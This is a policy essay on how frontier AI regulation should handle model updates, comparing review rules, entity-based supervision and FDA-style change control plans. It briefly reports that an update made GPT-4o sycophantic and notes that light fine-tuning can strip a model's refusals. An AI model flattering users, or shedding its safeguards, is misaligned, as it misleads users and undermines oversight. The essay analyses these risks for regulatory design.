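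Test results describe one version of a model, but officials also learn about the developer from testing. If a chatbot refused to help with nerve agents in 998 of 1,000 attempts in January, that figure applies only to the January weights and filters. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety depends largely on the systems and processes around a model. If they are right, some of what officials learned in January, such as how closely the developer monitors misuse, is still useful in June.

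Evidence about a company can go out of date too. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within the past two years.

Updates can also be dangerous, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. MIRI made this point to the senators, but it was mainly worried about people who download or steal the weights. The point doesn't show how often developers' own updates have this effect.

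*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a better reason to worry about a developer's own updates. It warns that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. A developer may therefore sincerely call an update minor and still be wrong.

The argument is weakest where it concludes that the old approval lapses. Evidence about the January version loses value gradually as the model changes. It is nearly as good as before if the developer has changed only the chatbot's tone, but it may be of little use after a month of training on chemistry papers.

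The need for new evidence also doesn't establish a need for new approval. Anderljung and colleagues recommended repeating a risk assessment, and updating the safeguards, when significant information about a model's abilities emerges after release. They listed licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards, but they didn't recommend requiring a new license whenever such information emerges. The case for requiring approval as well as retesting assumes that developers can't be relied on to act on a bad result. ARI's claim about broken commitments supports this premise, but it is the one developers would dispute most.

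### Small changes and convenient labels

A rule that exempts minor updates can miss a large change made in small steps, even if the developer did not plan it that way. Suppose officials exempt any update that raises a model's score on a test of laboratory skills by less than two points. A developer that makes a dozen updates worth a point and a half each would raise the score by 18 points without applying for approval.

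Officials could prevent it by comparing each version with the last one they approved rather than with the previous one. The second update would then be three points above the approved version, and the developer would have to apply. The evaluation in S.5616 would suit this approach because its baseline, a person working without a covered model, stays the same when the model changes. Somebody would still have to run the evaluation on each version.

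Developers would also have a reason to describe new models as updates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies a similar problem in rules that count training compute. If a rule counts only one end-to-end training run, or leaves out discarded branches, a developer can keep a substantial part of its development compute out of the total. Similarly, a developer that wanted to avoid an application could choose where to say an old model ended and a new one began.

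Requiring approval for every update would make the label irrelevant, which is probably the best argument for the rule. But officials would still need to decide what counts as an update. A developer might correct a typo in the system prompt, or show an experimental version to one percent of its users for an hour. If the rule exempted such changes, developers would argue about the exemption, though with less at stake.

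Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that any definition of a new model would work well. They thought a very exacting one would be unworkable and burdensome, and a more general one could easily miss the changes that matter.

### The case against

Most updates are probably harmless, though no one appears to have published a count. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it made little sense to require significant disclosures for every minor tweak to a model's weights, so they would presumably object more strongly to requiring approval for each one.

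No one can know that an update is harmless without testing it. That justifies at least a short set of tests for each new version, but not a federal decision each time. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was already doing something similar by running a subset of tests on small changes.

The government would also have too few people to make those decisions. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government examine developers' models and safety practices in five areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Yet it concedes that the government "probably cannot sustain the throughput" needed to examine every developer continuously. Because ARI wants strict federal oversight, its concession is stronger evidence than the same complaint from a company would be.

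If five developers each released ten versions a year, and examiners checked every version in all five areas, they would do 250 examinations a year, or about one every working day. Congress could hire more examiners. ARI would also let accredited private organizations do some of the examinations if enough of them prove competent, but the government would always do a share.

The most serious objection to requiring approval for every update is delay. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that people can trick its chatbot into giving instructions for making a nerve agent, and has a repaired version ready on Tuesday. If the repair needs approval, the developer must either leave the dangerous version running or shut the service down while officials examine the repaired one.

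Opponents of release delays usually make a broader argument about competition. After the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks was writing about new models. Supporters of renewed approval should be more troubled by the argument about repairs, because their rule could make people less safe by delaying fixes.

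Supporters could propose an exception for urgent repairs, but developers would then have a reason to call every update a repair. A narrower, safer exception could let a developer immediately restore a version that officials had approved, or add a filter without changing the weights, as long as it reported the change within a few days. Retrained weights would need more care, since training that fixes one flaw may introduce another.

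### Release dates and the 90-day review

OpenAI's recent releases give some idea of how often officials would have to decide. The first four dates below come from Epoch AI's table of models.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
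| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 |

Every gap is shorter than the 90 days that S.5616 would allow for a review. If officials had accepted a notice for each model on its release date and used the full period, they would have been reviewing three OpenAI models at once in early March. They would have finished reviewing GPT-5.2 after OpenAI had released two successors.

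Like OpenAI, Anthropic releases new models often. Epoch AI's table lists Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28 and Fable 5 on June 9, with gaps of 70, 42 and 12 days.

These dates don't show that S.5616 would have delayed any of the models. The bill makes reviews optional, lets officials finish them early, and probably lets a developer launch a model during the review. It might not have covered these models anyway. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which Epoch AI labels a speculative estimate. The table gives no figure for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

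According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June only to organizations the government approved, after the administration pushed it to limit access. Under S.5616, that limited release would have been a deployment. Counting from late June instead of July changes the gaps on either side to nine or ten weeks, still less than 90 days.

A real approval requirement would delay releases, but 90-day reviews would not necessarily make them less frequent. If officials could review several models at once, each model would come out about three months later, but releases would still be seven or eight weeks apart. If officials could review only one model from each developer at a time, OpenAI could release about four a year, and its backlog would keep growing.

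The table also understates the number of decisions, because it leaves out smaller models and unnumbered updates. Epoch AI lists two cheaper versions of GPT-5.4, mini and nano, released twelve days after the main one. GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update that did not change its name.

A developer that had to wait three months for approval could lose most of a model's commercial advantage. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024, the top model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. An American developer that had to wait while its rivals did not would often lose the lead before it could sell the model. If every American developer had to wait equally long, their ranking relative to one another might hardly change, but foreign developers would gain some ground.

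President Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set a shorter period for voluntary reviews. It lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. In the table above, only the 28-day gap before GPT-5.4 is shorter. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR expected some people to disagree with the length of the period but called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

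### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer, which avoids having to decide which versions are new. Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, suggests covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Ball later called S.2938 a federal veto point.

The paper compares AI developers with banks and drug companies. What a drug company does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug riskier, so it makes sense for regulators to assess each drug. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A developer that updates its chatbot every few weeks is more like the bank.

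Under one version of the proposal, a developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its models substantially more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm. A developer that connected its chatbot to laboratory equipment might have to disclose this, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

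Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no legal consequence would then depend on where one model ends and the next begins. That seems right, but the developer would still have to decide whether a gain was "substantial". Any dispute with officials would at least be about risk rather than what to call the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new abilities would still be difficult to detect and measure.

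A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. The paper replies that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models from much smaller companies. The company that fine-tuned an open model for crime novelists would spend far less than $1 billion, yet its version could help someone make a nerve agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. This is a large gap, because removing a model's refusals is one of the cheapest dangerous changes.

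Disclosure alone also leaves the developer in charge of what happens next. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, and mention options from disclosure to the constant inspections nuclear plants face. ARI's blueprint goes further than disclosure and would give each developer a standing team of examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination, and senior officials could order a dangerous model out of service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

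An article in Lawfare discusses giving the job to a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with a government agency supervising it. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organization or that its rules would be stifling. The article argues that every regulatory scheme faces these dangers and that careful design can limit them.

The 2023 framework is the Senate document closest to this approach, since its license probably belongs to the company. A bill based on it would need a workable definition of the companies it covers, a schedule for reports, a duty to disclose major changes between reports, and a clear power to audit companies that already have a license.

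S.2938 would need fewer changes to do this. Its duties already fall on developers, and one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternatives is to regulate any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. But the bill requires developers to supply information only when the Secretary of Energy asks for it, so Congress would have to require them to report regularly and to disclose major changes without being asked.

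### Notice for every change, review for some

Officials could instead require notice of every change and choose which ones to review. Most notices could be a single line in a monthly log stating what the developer changed, when, and which tests it repeated. A change that raised the model's score on a dangerous task, gave it a powerful new tool or loosened a filter would need a fuller notice before release. Officials could then ask the developer to wait while they reviewed the change, if Congress gave them that power.

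Officials could also check a random share of the updates labeled minor, to discourage developers from mislabeling serious ones. If they checked 5 percent, a developer that mislabeled ten serious updates would have about a 40 percent chance of having at least one examined. That might deter a large company if the penalty were high, though a short test could still fail to reveal the problem.

This approach suits models that run on the developer's own servers, where a developer can usually undo a bad update within a day or so. It suits published weights much less well, because nobody can recall them. Approval before release is easier to justify for published weights. Delaying repairs would also matter less, because a developer can't force people who have downloaded a model to install the repaired version.

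Trump's June order offers one way to choose what to review. It told officials to create a classified test of a model's cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on reaches that level. Officials could run the same test on an updated version and give it the longer review if it had reached that level since the last test.

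However, the order doesn't say whether updates count, and it rules out using its model-deployment section to create a mandatory license or clearance. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework it developed under the order, including the thresholds. A company outside the discussions would have trouble knowing whether its update needed attention. A binding notice rule would need public criteria, even if the government kept the test questions secret.

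The process in S.5616 already resembles this, since a developer sends a notice and officials decide whether to review the model. But the bill doesn't clearly require a notice for an update, has no short form for minor updates, and gives officials no way to open a review after the 90 days. Regulations could create a short form and probably require the notice, but Congress would have to add a clear power to review a model later.

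S.2938 would need a duty to notify and some power to act on a bad result. The April 2024 framework requires notice before training, so it would not cover any update that involves no training. It lets officials decide only whether to grant a license.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

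For example, a company might sell software that finds broken bones in X-rays. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the new version misses no more broken bones than the old one. If the company wanted the software to find tumors as well, it would have to apply again.

A chatbot developer could propose a similar plan. It might allow monthly fine-tuning for tone and accuracy, using no more than 1 percent of the original training computation. The developer would run the same biology and cybersecurity tests on each new version, and could release it only if no score was more than two points above that of the version officials had approved. The plan would not cover new tools, looser filters or publication of the weights.

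This would let routine updates through without delay, and the fixed comparison would stop small changes from accumulating unnoticed. It would also make the developer classify its changes in front of officials before it had a finished product it was eager to launch. The EU's definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes changes that a provider planned in its first assessment.

Chatbots are a harder case than X-ray software, though. X-ray software does one task, and doctors can check whether a bone is broken. A general-purpose model may acquire an ability that nobody thought to test for, since, as MIRI warned, nobody can yet measure everything a model can do. A developer could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous, so officials would need the power to suspend plans as well as approve them.

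The fast-track form that the Center for AI Policy proposed would exempt whole models but not harmless changes to a powerful one, so it would not help here.

The April 2024 framework is the easiest of the four documents to combine with advance approval, because officials could attach a plan for updates to its license. A bill based on it would have to say who approves a plan, how long the plan lasts, and what happens to a developer that goes beyond it. It would also need to require audits, since officials would otherwise have to rely on the developer's word that an update stayed within the plan.

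S.5616 has no approval step for models, so a plan would have to exempt updates from the requirement to send a new notice. The Under Secretary might create this exemption by regulation, but a clause in the bill, like the one Congress wrote for the FDA, would be easier to defend in court. S.2938 doesn't require a new notice or approval for an update, so a plan there could only set out in advance which changes the Department of Energy would want to test.
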